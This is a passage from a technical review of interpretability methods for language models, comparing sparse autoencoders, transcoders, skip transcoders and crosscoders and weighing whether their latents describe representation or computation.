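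It is less clear why the SAE failed. An SAE has to use one linear map to work out from y which eight neurons were active, and the neurons' output directions overlap. Suppose eight neurons are active with strength 1 and the SAE reads each latent along its decoder direction. Random directions in 256 dimensions have cosines of about 1/16, so a latent that should be off gets a reading of typical size √8/16, or about 0.18. Among 8,192 latents, the largest of these false readings is about 0.18 × √(2 ln 8192), or 0.75. A latent that should be off could easily displace a neuron active at 0.6 from the top eight. A trained encoder can do better, and the real directions aren't random, but the true decoder may still not give an SAE its lowest error. The transcoder doesn't have this problem, because it could copy V_in and V_out and get zero error.

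One could find out by fixing the SAE's decoder at the true output directions, training only the encoder, and comparing the errors. An error below 0.038 would mean that ordinary training had missed a better solution. Otherwise, the SAE's objective itself favours the wrong vectors.

The researchers offer a different explanation, but it is too strong. They argue that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but unfaithful, while a transcoder can't because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. However, Olah's memorising latent was a convenient, unfaithful solution, and a transcoder found it. In the researchers' own experiment, the transcoder's error was only 1% and an exact solution was available, yet its decoder directions were on average only moderately close to the true ones. Its encoder directions were further off, with an average similarity of 0.564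 to the true input directions. The researchers matched encoder and decoder directions separately, so these averages don't show how many latents resemble a single neuron in both its input and output directions.

The experiment covers one layer of a small model trained only on children's stories. The MLP is also built like a transcoder, which could give the transcoder an unfair advantage. The researchers reply that the transcoder still did better with four or sixteen active latents and with the other recipes, when its selection rule no longer matched the MLP's. This only partly addresses the concern, because in every version each transcoder latent still responds to x along a single direction, as this model's neurons do. Most current language models have gated neurons, which don't work this way.

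### How many transcoder latents follow a neuron?

In ordinary models, researchers can at least compare latents with the MLP's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls the neuron copies described earlier "neuron features".

Identifying them takes an input direction for each neuron, and a gated neuron has two sets of input weights. Its activation is σ(g)u, where g is the reading of x along its gate weights w_gate and u is the reading along its other input weights w_up. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation changes with x roughly along

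u w_gate + g w_up

If g and u are about the same size, this points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. The researchers therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, so the 10,240 neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units.

A latent can write nearly the same direction as a neuron but fire on quite different tokens, so it matters that their encoders are similar too. The researchers examined 301 latents from Gemma 3 4B that each wrote nearly the same direction as some neuron but varied in how closely their encoders matched the neuron's. When the cosine similarity between the encoders was above 0.85, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the latent fired. When it was between 0.3 and 0.5, the prediction was only slightly better than guessing.

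Neuron features are common, but their share varies widely between models. Across 13 public transcoders, they made up between 14% and 59% of latent activations in the second half of the layers, and more than half in seven of them. The share usually rises with depth, though it falls in two models. In circuit graphs, which show the latents that contribute most to a prediction, neuron features made up at most 33% of the latents in the first third of the layers. In the last third, they made up at least 40% for all but one of the transcoders tested.

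Of all transcoder latents, neuron features have the best support as claims about computation, because we can identify the part of the MLP each one describes and test that part directly. Latents that only partly resemble neurons are harder to judge, as the addition experiment in Llama 3.1 8B shows. In that experiment, 87 latents in one transcoder wrote to the part of the output space that the 28 addition neurons use. Of these, 63 were close to one of the neurons and 24 were less close. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect.

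The researchers conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. I don't think the numbers support this, since removing the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points. A better explanation is that the two groups partly duplicate each other, so the model can work without the 24 as long as the 63 remain.

### Which latents come back after retraining?

Researchers trained TopK transcoders of different sizes at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted how many latents recurred when they trained again with a new seed. A latent counted as recurring if its cosine similarity to a latent from the other run was above 0.7 on both sides.

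| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur with a new seed | Recurring latents that are neuron features | Other recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

The paper emphasises that most recurring latents are neuron features and that widening the dictionary adds few new stable ones. The last column is more favourable to large transcoders. The number of recurring latents that aren't neuron features grew about fivefold, and in the largest transcoder they made up most of the recurring latents, though still only about 1% of the dictionary.

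The training recipe matters even more. About 202,000 of the JumpReLU transcoder's latents fired on the test text, and 67,000 of them, or a third, were recurring. Most of these recurring latents were not neuron features. The claim that only neuron features are stable is therefore roughly true for TopK transcoders but false for JumpReLU ones.

The two SAEs described earlier, trained on the same layer's MLP output, allow a rough comparison with the 256,000-latent transcoders because they had the same number of latents and the same number active. About 8% of the transcoder's latents recurred, against 4.8% of the SAE's. Excluding neuron features, the figures were about 3% and 1.2%, although the paper defined neuron features more loosely for the SAEs. The transcoders were somewhat more stable, but in both methods nearly all the latents that weren't neuron features changed with the seed.

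Starting weights help to explain this instability. In the TopK transcoders, the encoders of neuron features had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions, while those of other latents often stayed close to theirs. If the MLP's inputs barely vary along some direction, an encoder can keep its starting component along that direction without raising the loss, and that component comes from the random seed rather than the MLP. The JumpReLU transcoder differed here too, since most of its latents that still fired had moved a long way from where they started, whether or not they resembled a neuron.

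### Latents that are easy to name but hard to confirm

The experiment with two-word phrases shows that a latent can be easy to interpret even when there is no good evidence that the MLP uses it. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder had matching latents for 75.6% of the phrases, which made it look as if the transcoder had separated phrases that the neurons mix together.

Results from another model, Qwen 3 4B, make that less certain. A Matryoshka transcoder had matching latents for 21.7% of the phrases, but a plain TopK transcoder had them for only 2.6%, even though the two detected the phrases about equally well. The network was the same, so the training recipe must account for most of the difference. A researcher might therefore report that the model has many units for phrases or hardly any, depending on which transcoder they used.

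Neurons sometimes pass this test. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, 20.1% of the selected neurons matched their phrase. A model with enough neurons may have a separate neuron for some phrases.

Many transcoder latents, like the phrase latents, can be named but often disappear after retraining, and together they add little to the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. Their labels may correctly describe when they fire, but the claim that the MLP computes them needs other evidence.

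### Is resembling a neuron the right test?

A transcoder latent could be a real unit of the computation without resembling any neuron, because under the superposition hypothesis an MLP can spread one feature over many neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* describes an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons that was trained to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One neuron in the smaller MLP combined body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". A transcoder that recovered the sparse MLP's neurons from the smaller MLP would have found the right units, but few if any of them would count as neuron features. Training an SAE and a transcoder on the smaller MLP would be a harder and more realistic test than the one on the sparse model. The sparse MLP's neurons would be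 only an approximate answer key, though, because the imitation has a normalised error of 0.078.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives evidence that comparing weights can miss similarities in what two MLPs compute. The researchers trained new gated MLPs to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. An imitation with the same design and number of neurons reproduced only 72.6% of the original neurons by the cosine test, and one with a quarter as many neurons reproduced 6.3%. The researchers then checked whether a smaller MLP's output still distinguished the tokens on which an original neuron was highly active. Under a looser cosine threshold, about 9% of the original neurons had a counterpart in the quarter-sized MLP, and another 7% had none but still passed this check. In those cases, several neurons together distinguished the tokens, though each only weakly resembled the original neuron.

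Other latents also follow neurons more closely than their weights suggest. When a typical latent in a TopK transcoder fired, the neuron with the most similar weights was among the 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. In the "red" example, a combination of four neurons' output directions had a cosine of 0.85 with one latent's decoder direction, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. These latents may describe groups of neurons that act together, which would be a legitimate claim about computation. To confirm this, researchers would need to change those neurons in the original MLP and check whether the latent's contribution to y changes as expected.

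### Scores for interpretability and prediction

In an earlier, simpler comparison from 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP input, both at the same layer of Pythia 410M, without knowing which method each latent came from. They judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clearer difference was that 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the interpretable transcoder latents.

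They also replaced the MLP's output with each dictionary's and measured how much the language model's predictions worsened. At the same sparsity, transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs on the MLP output in three models. But they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. Later that year, *Gemma Scope* found that transcoders harmed Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs did at the same sparsity.

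*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* measured interpretability automatically. A language model wrote a description of each latent from 40 examples. It then had to use the description to tell which texts activated the latent (detection) and whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated it (fuzzing). The table gives the results for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents in each dictionary and SAEs trained on the MLP output.

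| Measure | SAE, 32 active | Transcoder, 32 active | SAE, 64 active | Transcoder, 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 67.2% | 77.5% |
| Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Increase in the model's prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.79% | 1.46% |

The transcoder's latents were clearly easier to describe than the SAE's, and their descriptions were more accurate on weak activations. But the transcoder degraded the model's predictions more, especially with 64 active latents. On three larger models, the researchers compared SAEs only with skip transcoders, which had latents that were easier to describe and degraded predictions less. These results don't show that a plain transcoder is better overall.

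The difference in interpretability may come from the encoder's input, which is x for a transcoder and y for an SAE on the MLP output. If an MLP writes the same direction for several unrelated kinds of text, an SAE latent for that direction fires on all of them, which makes it hard to describe from examples even if it represents y correctly. A transcoder can have a separate latent for each kind of text. This would also explain why Dunefsky and colleagues found almost no difference, since their SAE and transcoder had the same input. The two studies used different models and methods, so this explanation is tentative. Comparing the interpretability of a transcoder, an SAE on x and an SAE on y in the same model would test it.

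None of these scores shows which method describes the network correctly. Detection and fuzzing depend only on when a latent fires, so a latent could score perfectly even if its decoder direction were wrong. Olah's memorising latent would score very well because it fires on one recognisable input. The prediction loss tests all the latents together on ordinary text, where a dictionary can give the right output for the wrong reason.

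Mazur and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison. In their image generator, the two methods had similar errors at the same sparsity. This is good evidence that researchers can get the transcoder's links between layers without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show that those links are real.

### Do the circuits predict anything?

A more direct test is whether a transcoder helps people predict or control what the model does. Dunefsky and colleagues ran such a test on a known behaviour of GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model favours two-digit endings greater than 37. Earlier work had traced much of this behaviour to one MLP. Using 100 such prompts, the researchers kept only a few of that MLP's transcoder latents, or only a few of its neurons, and measured how much of the behaviour remained.

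With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. The most important latents fired on years in a certain range and raised the probability of later years, which suggests a simple account of how the MLP produces the behaviour. But adding the 24th latent, which raised all the year endings about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

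Mazur and colleagues used circuit graphs to choose which latents to change in the image generator. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing latents chosen from the graph worked more often than changing only the latent they were trying to explain. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of latents chosen because they fired together with that latent. The second comparison is more informative because researchers could also use an SAE to choose latents that fire together, so the graph evidently added information that the activations alone didn't provide.

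People judged the images without knowing which had been altered, which makes the result more convincing. However, the researchers chose their cases after inspecting about 2,000 latents and 150 graphs, so the successes don't show how often a graph is right. The transcoder also replaced the MLP whose latent they were changing during each intervention, so the experiment tests how the rest of the generator responds to the latent's output, but not whether the original MLP would have produced that output.

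### Attempts to combine the two approaches

Some researchers have tried to tie a dictionary's latents more closely to the network's computation while keeping them readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* builds neurons into the transcoder for this purpose. In one version, each neuron has 16 latents for each sign, which can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. The latents then divide the neuron's activity into narrower meanings. This design raised the transcoder's share of unexplained variance by only 0.026.

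Another version adds a training reward for encoder and decoder directions that combine up to four neurons. It raised the unexplained share by 0.018 and made the model's predictions somewhat worse, but its Jacobian agreed better with the MLP's. In both versions, training makes the latents resemble neurons, so the resemblance is no longer evidence that the transcoder discovered anything. The benefit is that researchers get a short list of neurons to test for each latent.

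Farnik and colleagues proposed Jacobian SAEs in 2025. Their method leaves the original MLP in place and trains one SAE on x and another on y together, with a penalty on the connections between the two sets of latents. The penalty is proportional to the sum of |J_ji| over all pairs, where J_ji is the connection from latent i before the MLP to latent j after it (the sum over hidden neurons given earlier). Calculating every connection would take far too much computation, but with TopK SAEs only the active latents matter. With 32 active on each side, there are 1,024 connections per token. Farnik and colleagues found that they could make the connections much sparser while preserving the model's performance about as well as ordinary SAEs do. The connections were also sparser in trained language models than in the same models with randomised weights, so the sparsity partly reflects something the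 models learned.

A Jacobian SAE leaves the computing to the real MLP, so it can't introduce a false mechanism the way a transcoder can. Its connections describe how the MLP responds to small changes. But those connections depend on the input, so they don't provide the fixed weights that made transcoders attractive for tracing circuits. The connections also run between SAE latents, which the network may not use as units.

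Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices, rather than its activations, into many simple parts that add up to the original weights. It trains those parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Removing a part is therefore always a possible change to the original weights, which is the strict requirement that Olah's memorising latent failed. Each part is more clearly connected to the network than a transcoder latent is, but the parts may still not be the right ones, because the same weights can be divided into simple parts in more than one way.

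## What does a latent mean in a skip transcoder?

A plain transcoder has to send everything in the MLP's output through its latents, including anything the MLP merely passes along. A skip transcoder adds a second route, a matrix that maps the input straight to the output:

ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b

The latents z come from the same kind of encoder as before. The matrix W_skip acts on every input, but only the latents count towards the sparsity penalty or the TopK limit. The latents therefore describe only the part of the output that the linear path doesn't produce, and the output can be split between the two in more than one way.

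### What the linear path adds

In a plain transcoder, each active latent adds one outer product to the Jacobian, so 32 active latents give a matrix of rank 32 at most. The Jacobian of an MLP with hundreds of active neurons can have a much higher rank. Imitating purely linear behaviour takes especially many active latents. Even a single direction takes two latents, since x₁ = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), and one of them is active on almost every input. A linear map that uses all 2,560 input dimensions of Gemma 3 4B would need at least 2,560 active latents. W_skip can represent any such map with 6.6 million weights, while the encoder and decoder of a dictionary with 262,144 latents have about 1.3 billion.

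Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed the skip transcoder in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They found that the skip path lowered reconstruction error without making the latents harder to describe. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports the same for a skip transcoder with 32 active latents, trained on 8 billion tokens for the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Its W_dec and W_skip both started at zero, so the initial output weights didn't favor either path.

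McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the largest later use of skip transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained transcoders with and without the skip path, and those with it had lower error at the same number of active latents. For one prompt, they also built attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through the active latents. With the skip path, fewer latents accounted for the same share of the total influence on the prediction.

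It is less clear how much this improvement affects the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* added a skip path to a sparsified MLP, which keeps the original MLP's most active neurons and corrects their output with a trained linear map. The skip path reduced the reconstruction error in every model but didn't bring the predictions closer to the original model's. However, the correction had already been tuned to match the original model's predictions, so a skip path might help a plain transcoder more.

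A single linear map also seems too rigid to capture all of an MLP's roughly linear behaviour. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) tested a design called Mixture of Decoders, in which each active unit applies a linear map instead of adding one direction to the output. This design consistently preserved the model's predictions better than skip transcoders at the same sparsity, even though the skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 3B had 10 million more parameters.

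### When a latent disappears without a disagreement

Suppose an MLP takes two numbers and computes

y = (0.5x₁, ReLU(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ can each be positive or negative. A plain transcoder needs latents for both outputs. A skip transcoder can put 0.5x₁ in W_skip and keep one latent, ReLU(x₂), for the second output.

An SAE trained on y still needs latents for the first output, because it has to reconstruct 0.5x₁ as part of y. The skip transcoder has no matching latents, but neither dictionary is wrong. The SAE shows that y contains 0.5x₁, and the skip transcoder shows that the MLP can produce it without a threshold. In a language model, a concept that the MLP copies or rotates could have a clear SAE latent and no skip-transcoder latent.

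The skip path also limits what a search through the latents can find. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested how well the single most relevant unit detects each of 113 properties of text in eight models, two of which had skip transcoders. For one of these, Gemma 2 2B, the average detection score was 0.780 for the latents and 0.851 for neurons, the widest gap of the eight. Concepts carried by the linear path could explain this gap. But for the other, Llama 3.2 1B, the gap was 0.045, about the same as for several plain transcoders, and the dictionaries also differed in other ways. A fair test would compare the same transcoder trained with and without the skip path.

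### Two exact answers for the same MLP

The second output in the example can also be divided differently, because

ReLU(x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(−x₂)

The skip path can carry x₂ itself, leaving a latent that fires only when x₂ is negative and cancels what the skip path wrote. More generally, if the skip path carries a share s of x₂, with s between 0 and 1, the latents have to supply

(1 − s) ReLU(x₂) + s ReLU(−x₂)

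Every value of s reproduces the MLP exactly:

| Share of x₂ on the skip path | Latents needed | Skip + latents at x₂ = 3 | Skip + latents at x₂ = −3 | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU(x₂) | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ReLU(−x₂) | 3 + 0 = 3 | −3 + 3 = 0 | 0.5 |
| ½ | ½ReLU(x₂) and ½ReLU(−x₂) | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 | 1 |

The averages assume that x₂ is symmetric about zero. The first two versions are then equally sparse, so training on this data doesn't favor either one. An L1 penalty doesn't rule out the third version either, because the average total activation is the same for every s.

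The SAE's latent for the second output fires when x₂ is positive. In the version with s = 1, the skip transcoder's latent writes the same direction, so their decoder cosine is 1, but it fires exactly when the SAE's latent is inactive. If x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1, their activation correlation is −0.6. A researcher who compared only decoders would report that the two latents match perfectly.

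This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the earlier one, in which a latent read x₂ where the neuron read x₁. Here the versions are the same function, so neither unusual inputs nor Jacobian matching can distinguish them.

Looking inside the MLP shows that its neuron is on when x₂ is positive, as in the first version. At x₂ = −3, switching off that neuron leaves the output at 0, but removing the latent in the second version changes the output from 0 to −3. Someone who took the second result as evidence about the MLP would conclude that it actively suppresses negative values, when it doesn't respond to them.

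The same thing can happen with every neuron in a ReLU MLP, because reversing a neuron's input direction n_k and adding the matrix o_k n_kᵀ to the skip path leaves the function unchanged. An MLP with 1,000 neurons therefore has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ exact versions of this kind. McDougall and colleagues expect the skip path to leave the decoder with "genuinely new or nonlinear structure". This is reasonable for a direction like x₁, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, and a latent that cancels the skip path isn't new structure in the MLP. Interpretability scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because "x₂ is negative" is as easy to describe as "x₂ is positive".

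### What could settle the division

Real activations are rarely symmetric, so sparsity often determines whether the transcoder learns a latent for positive or negative values. If x₂ is positive on 10% of tokens, a latent for positive values is active on that 10% and a latent for negative values is active on nearly all the rest, so training favours the first. If x₂ is positive on 90% of tokens, training favours the latent for negative values. The transcoder learns a latent for whichever sign is rarer, regardless of when the neuron is on.

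This should usually give sensible results for neurons that fire strongly but rarely. In the skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, latents that closely copy a neuron made up 54.8% of latent activations two-thirds of the way through the model. That is close to the 59.2% in a plain transcoder of about the same width for Llama 3.1 8B, so the linear path hasn't made neuron copies rare. Researchers could look for reversed copies by checking the signs of the encoder and decoder matches. If a latent's decoder points along a neuron's output direction but its encoder points opposite to the neuron's input direction, the latent is probably cancelling part of the skip path.

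Another option is to train the linear path to do as much as possible by itself. *Beyond Dense States* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a language model that reasons through a series of internal vectors instead of written words. A skip path and a set of TopK latents together compute each new vector, and an extra loss term trains the skip path to predict that vector without the latents. In the example above, with x₂ symmetric, the best straight-line fit to ReLU(x₂) has a slope of ½, so the extra term would favour the third version, which needs twice as many active latents as the other two.

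Their results also show how much the division of work between the latents and the skip path affects the apparent importance of the latents. The full system answered 40.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Switching off the latents lowered this to 35.2%, while switching off the skip path lowered it to 0.3%. But a version trained without a skip path from the start scored 35.3%, so the 0.3% score doesn't show that latents can do almost nothing without a linear path. The system learned to use its latents while it was learning the task, so these results don't test how well a skip transcoder explains an existing MLP.

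For a ReLU MLP without biases, the weights provide a natural linear part. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) splits the activation function as ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Applying this to every neuron gives a linear part ½W_out W_in x and a remainder that is the same for x and −x. This split is unique, but it again gives the ½ version, which is less sparse.

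The gated MLPs in most current language models have no such linear part. Mijoski and Karbevski prove that, without biases, adding a nonzero linear map to a gated MLP of the usual kinds never gives another gated MLP. Each gated neuron multiplies two values computed from x, so near zero, halving the input cuts the output to roughly a quarter, whereas a linear map would halve it.

A skip path can still fit such an MLP well on real text, because normalisation keeps x away from zero and one of a neuron's two readings may barely change. If the gate reading g is always near 3, a neuron that computes σ(g)u outputs about 3u, which W_skip can reproduce. But if a researcher lowers g to 1, the neuron outputs less than u, while the skip path still gives about 3u. The skip path can therefore misrepresent the mechanism in the same way a latent can.

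### The residual stream transcoder

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose suggest adding the identity to the skip path. The resulting "residual stream transcoder" predicts the whole residual stream after the MLP instead of only what the MLP adds. They present this as a way to narrow the gap with SAEs, which researchers often train on the residual stream.

Write r for the residual stream before the MLP. The new target is r + y and the new prediction is r + ŷ, so the error is

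‖(r + y) − (r + ŷ)‖² = ‖y − ŷ‖²

Adding the identity doesn't change the transcoder's error, its latents, their activations or the evidence for their labels, and it doesn't require retraining. The practical benefit is that the dictionary now produces a vector that a researcher can put in the same place as an SAE's reconstruction.

The identity path gives the residual stream transcoder the same output space as an SAE on r + y, but the SAE's latents are still a claim about representation and the transcoder's are a claim about computation. The SAE needs a latent for the Polish surname direction that an earlier layer wrote. The transcoder copies that direction to its output through the identity path, so it needs no latent for it.

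It also makes the usual accuracy figures misleading. If r has a squared length of 100, y has a squared length of 4, and the two are perpendicular, a transcoder that predicts nothing about y has an error of 4/104, or about 4%. An SAE can reach that accuracy only by using its latents. Comparing the two by error and sparsity would favour the transcoder even if it had learned nothing about the MLP.

If we removed every linear path and trained the latents to predict r + y from r, they would have to carry the surname information, because they would have to describe both what the stream already contained and what the MLP changed. The sparsity limit would make this difficult, for the same reason that a plain transcoder has difficulty representing linear maps. We would also again have to distinguish latents that pass information along from latents that describe a step in the MLP.

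### Does a dense path hide computation?

A skip transcoder can look sparse because L0 doesn't count the computation done by the skip connection. For Gemma 3 4B, the skip connection uses all 6.6 million entries of W_skip on every token. A plain transcoder and a skip transcoder with 50 active latents each therefore don't give equally short explanations, even if the skip transcoder has a lower error. The smaller attribution graphs of McDougall and colleagues have the same weakness, since some of the missing latents may have been absorbed into the connections between the remaining ones.

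The best reply is that researchers can study a linear map directly. It has no thresholds, and it treats every input the same way. If an earlier latent i writes d_i and a later latent j reads e_j, a skip transcoder between them adds a second term to their direct connection:

z_i × (e_j · d_i + e_j · W_skip d_i)

Skip paths are compatible with attribution graphs, which researchers already use. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread defines the connections in these graphs as linear effects, and skip paths keep those effects linear. With ten MLPs between two latents, there are 1,024 routes, because each route can either use or bypass the skip path at each MLP, but a researcher can add up the effects of all the routes by multiplying matrices.

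A connection that can be calculated may still be hard to understand. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues studied another replacement for MLPs, which learns many linear maps that are each active only on certain inputs. To interpret a map, they trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of latents that the map connected most strongly. The results were hard to interpret, probably because of interference weights. The connections in use on a single prompt were clearer, though some of those were hard to interpret too. A skip path should be at least as difficult, since it is one large map that is always active.

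Lindsey and colleagues also describe their maps as purely computational and use SAEs to describe the inputs and outputs. They note that transcoder latents serve as both representation and computation. In a skip transcoder, the latents no longer account for everything the MLP writes, so a reader also needs an SAE to know what y contains.

It isn't safe to interpret W_skip without the latents either. In the version of the example where s = 1, the MLP copies x₂ only half the time, because the latent cancels the copy the other half. W_skip alone would suggest that the MLP always copies x₂. A researcher who finds a strong connection through W_skip should therefore check which latents write in the same direction before concluding that the MLP passes that input on.

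Researchers could use the Gemma Scope 2 release to measure how often the skip path changes the latents. The release includes transcoders of the same width and sparsity with and without the path, and for four layers of each model it adds transcoders trained with extra random seeds for one of those settings. Researchers could count the latents that disappear when the skip path is present, subtract the number that change with the seed alone, and test whether W_skip carries the missing directions.

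## Do crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders describe representation or computation?

SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders each describe one place in a network. A crosscoder covers several layers, so a single latent can combine activity at different depths. That latent describes representation or computation depending on which layers the encoder takes as input and which vectors the decoders are trained to produce.

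### One set of latents for several layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, start from a simple generalisation of the SAE. Write a^l for the activation at layer l. The crosscoder computes one list of latent activations from all the layers together, then reconstructs each layer with its own decoder:

z = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l + b_enc)

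â^l = W_dec^l z + b_dec^l

Latent i has one activation z_i, but a separate decoder direction d_i^l at every layer. With λ setting the weight of the sparsity penalty as before, the loss is

L = Σ_l ‖a^l − â^l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖

The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder directions. One could instead join those directions into one long vector and penalise its length, √(Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖²). For a latent whose decoder directions have length 1 at each of four layers, the sum is 4 and the joined length is 2. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, which makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and helps to find latents specific to one layer or model. The joined length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of latents active across the whole network. Later results show that each penalty can be misleading in its own way.

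This basic version is "acausal" because the activation at layer 10 can affect what the crosscoder reconstructs at layer 3, even though information in the network only flows forward. Lindsey and colleagues also trained versions that restrict which layers each latent reads from.

| Variant | Encoder reads | Decoders must produce | Claim made with a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers | The same layers | One feature is present at these layers, in these directions |
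| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones | What this layer contains predicts what later layers contain |
| Pre/post-MLP | The residual stream before one MLP | That vector and the MLP's output | The MLP's input contains this feature, its output does, or both do |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | What this layer contains predicts what later MLPs write |

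"Crosscoder" is therefore the name of an architecture, and someone who uses one may be making a claim about representation or about computation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes causal crosscoders as a generalisation of transcoders, but the acausal crosscoders it uses are trained to predict the same layers they read. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction, based on whether a crosscoder may read from layers later than the one it writes to.

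### When one latent spans several layers

An acausal crosscoder is an SAE trained on the concatenated activations of all the layers, but with a different sparsity penalty. Its latents are claims about representation, with the same supporting evidence and the same gaps as an SAE's. They are also claims that features at different layers, such as layer 3 and layer 9, are the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues treat features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ.

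That definition can hide a computation. Suppose the MLP in layer 4 writes a basketball direction whenever the residual stream contains a direction for Michael Jordan, and nothing else writes the basketball direction anywhere in the data. The two directions are then always active together after the MLP. A crosscoder covering the residual stream before and after that MLP could use two latents, or it could use one whose direction changes from "Jordan" to "Jordan plus basketball". If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the sparsity penalty is 3 for two latents and 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for one. Training therefore favours the single latent, and a reader would see one feature changing direction between layers even though the MLP has looked up a fact.

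Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all the residual-stream layers of an 18-layer model. Most latents had decoder vectors that grew to a peak length at one layer and then shrank, often gradually. Their directions also changed substantially across layers, even where the vectors stayed long. The researchers took these changes in direction as a sign that the residual stream doesn't simply relay these features. They didn't treat the gradual build-up as proof that several layers compute a feature together, because one layer could produce the feature and the next could amplify it.

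Long decoder directions at many layers are also weaker evidence of persistence than they look. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders mostly learn latents localised to particular layers. Their decoder lengths are spread evenly over depth, but on average only one or two layers drive each latent's activation. This doesn't prove that the features are local, since an encoder needs to read only one layer if every layer carries the same information. But it means that a latent's activation on a given input depends little on whether the feature is present at the other layers. Latents detected known concepts much better when training forced them to share structure across layers and randomly hid some layers.

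A weakly causal latent may only describe information that passes through layers unchanged, like the SAE latent for Polish surnames discussed earlier. Although it looks more like a claim about computation because it reads a single layer, its targets are residual streams, which keep whatever earlier layers wrote. A strictly causal latent needs no decoder for information that passes through unchanged, because the later MLPs don't write it.

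### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Researchers also train acausal crosscoders on the same layer of two models, usually a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat. Each latent has one decoder vector per model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the latent appears to represent something that fine-tuning added. Lindsey and colleagues compared a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model this way. Out of a million latents, they found between four and five thousand exclusive to each model.

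The penalty can produce these latents by itself, for the same reason that it makes an SAE leave out weak components of its target. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With λ = 1, the latent's best contributions to the two reconstructions are 2.5 and 0. The latent appears exclusive to the chat model, though the base model has the concept too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together represent what one shared latent could. The summed penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't steer training toward the shared latent.

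To test for both problems in Gemma 2 2B, they rescaled the direction of each supposedly chat-only latent and measured how well it explained the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 latents classed as chat-only in the L1 crosscoder weren't specific to the chat model. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem, because it doesn't penalise decoder lengths directly and because using two latents for one concept takes up two of the limited number that can be active.

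They then added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, and adding the other half closed 6%. This is evidence that later layers respond to these directions, and the crosscoder's loss can't provide such evidence. However, it doesn't explain what fine-tuning changed in the computation.

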